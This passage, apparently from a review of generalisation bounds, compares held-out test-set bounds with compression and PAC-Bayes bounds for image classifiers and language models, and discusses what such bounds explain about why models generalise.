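In Bazinet and colleagues' own comparison, the tightest bounds also came from held-out data. They trained one surrogate on a random part of the training set and tested it on the rest. This gave a bound of 17.4% for the ResNet18, lower than any bound that included a penalty for the surrogate's complexity.

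Training and certifying the compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates was close to using a train-test split. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained both surrogates on at least half of the CIFAR-10 training data. Describing what the compressed surrogate learned from the remaining data took only about 30 bytes, and the PAC-Bayes posterior moved less than 2 nats from its prior. This supports García-Pérez and colleagues' objection that learned priors on CIFAR-10 amount to splitting the data.

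The difference is just as large for language models. With 10,000 documents set aside before training, smoothing with α = 0.001 limits the loss to 17.7 nats per token, and Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 then gives a margin of 0.27 nats, compared with roughly 2 for quantised models. This guarantee also covers new documents, not only new tokens in old contexts. Training in a single pass allows another check with almost no extra work, because one can measure the loss on each new batch before training on it. Freedman's inequality then bounds the average risk of the successive versions of the model, but not the risk of the final version, and this bound doesn't require a code length.

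Zhu and colleagues could have obtained a smaller margin from a few thousand held-out prompts. To save computation, they estimated the student's training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 prompts, and the sampling error added 2.2 points to their margin. If the student had not been trained on those prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a total margin of 1.9 points.

A bound computed from the training set lets all the data go into training, which matters when examples are scarce. The bound also holds for every model in the code at once, so it stays valid however many of them somebody tries, whereas a test set loses its value once people use it to choose between models.

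The other reason to compute such a bound is to learn why a model generalises. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give this reason in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, for a bound based on how many internal features a language model uses. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but say that it gives no structural insight. Their case is weak, because they also freeze the model before evaluating it. The extra term in their bound accounts for selecting features on the evaluation data, and it would be just as small for a model that had memorised its training text.

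The compression bounds make a better case because their penalty measures how much information the model took from the training data. The penalty rises sharply when the labels are random, and also rises when a language model sees the same text repeatedly. A test score would reveal the same failures but would not connect them to the length of the model's description. The explanation is still incomplete because, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, their argument shows that trained models have low complexity but not why training finds such models.
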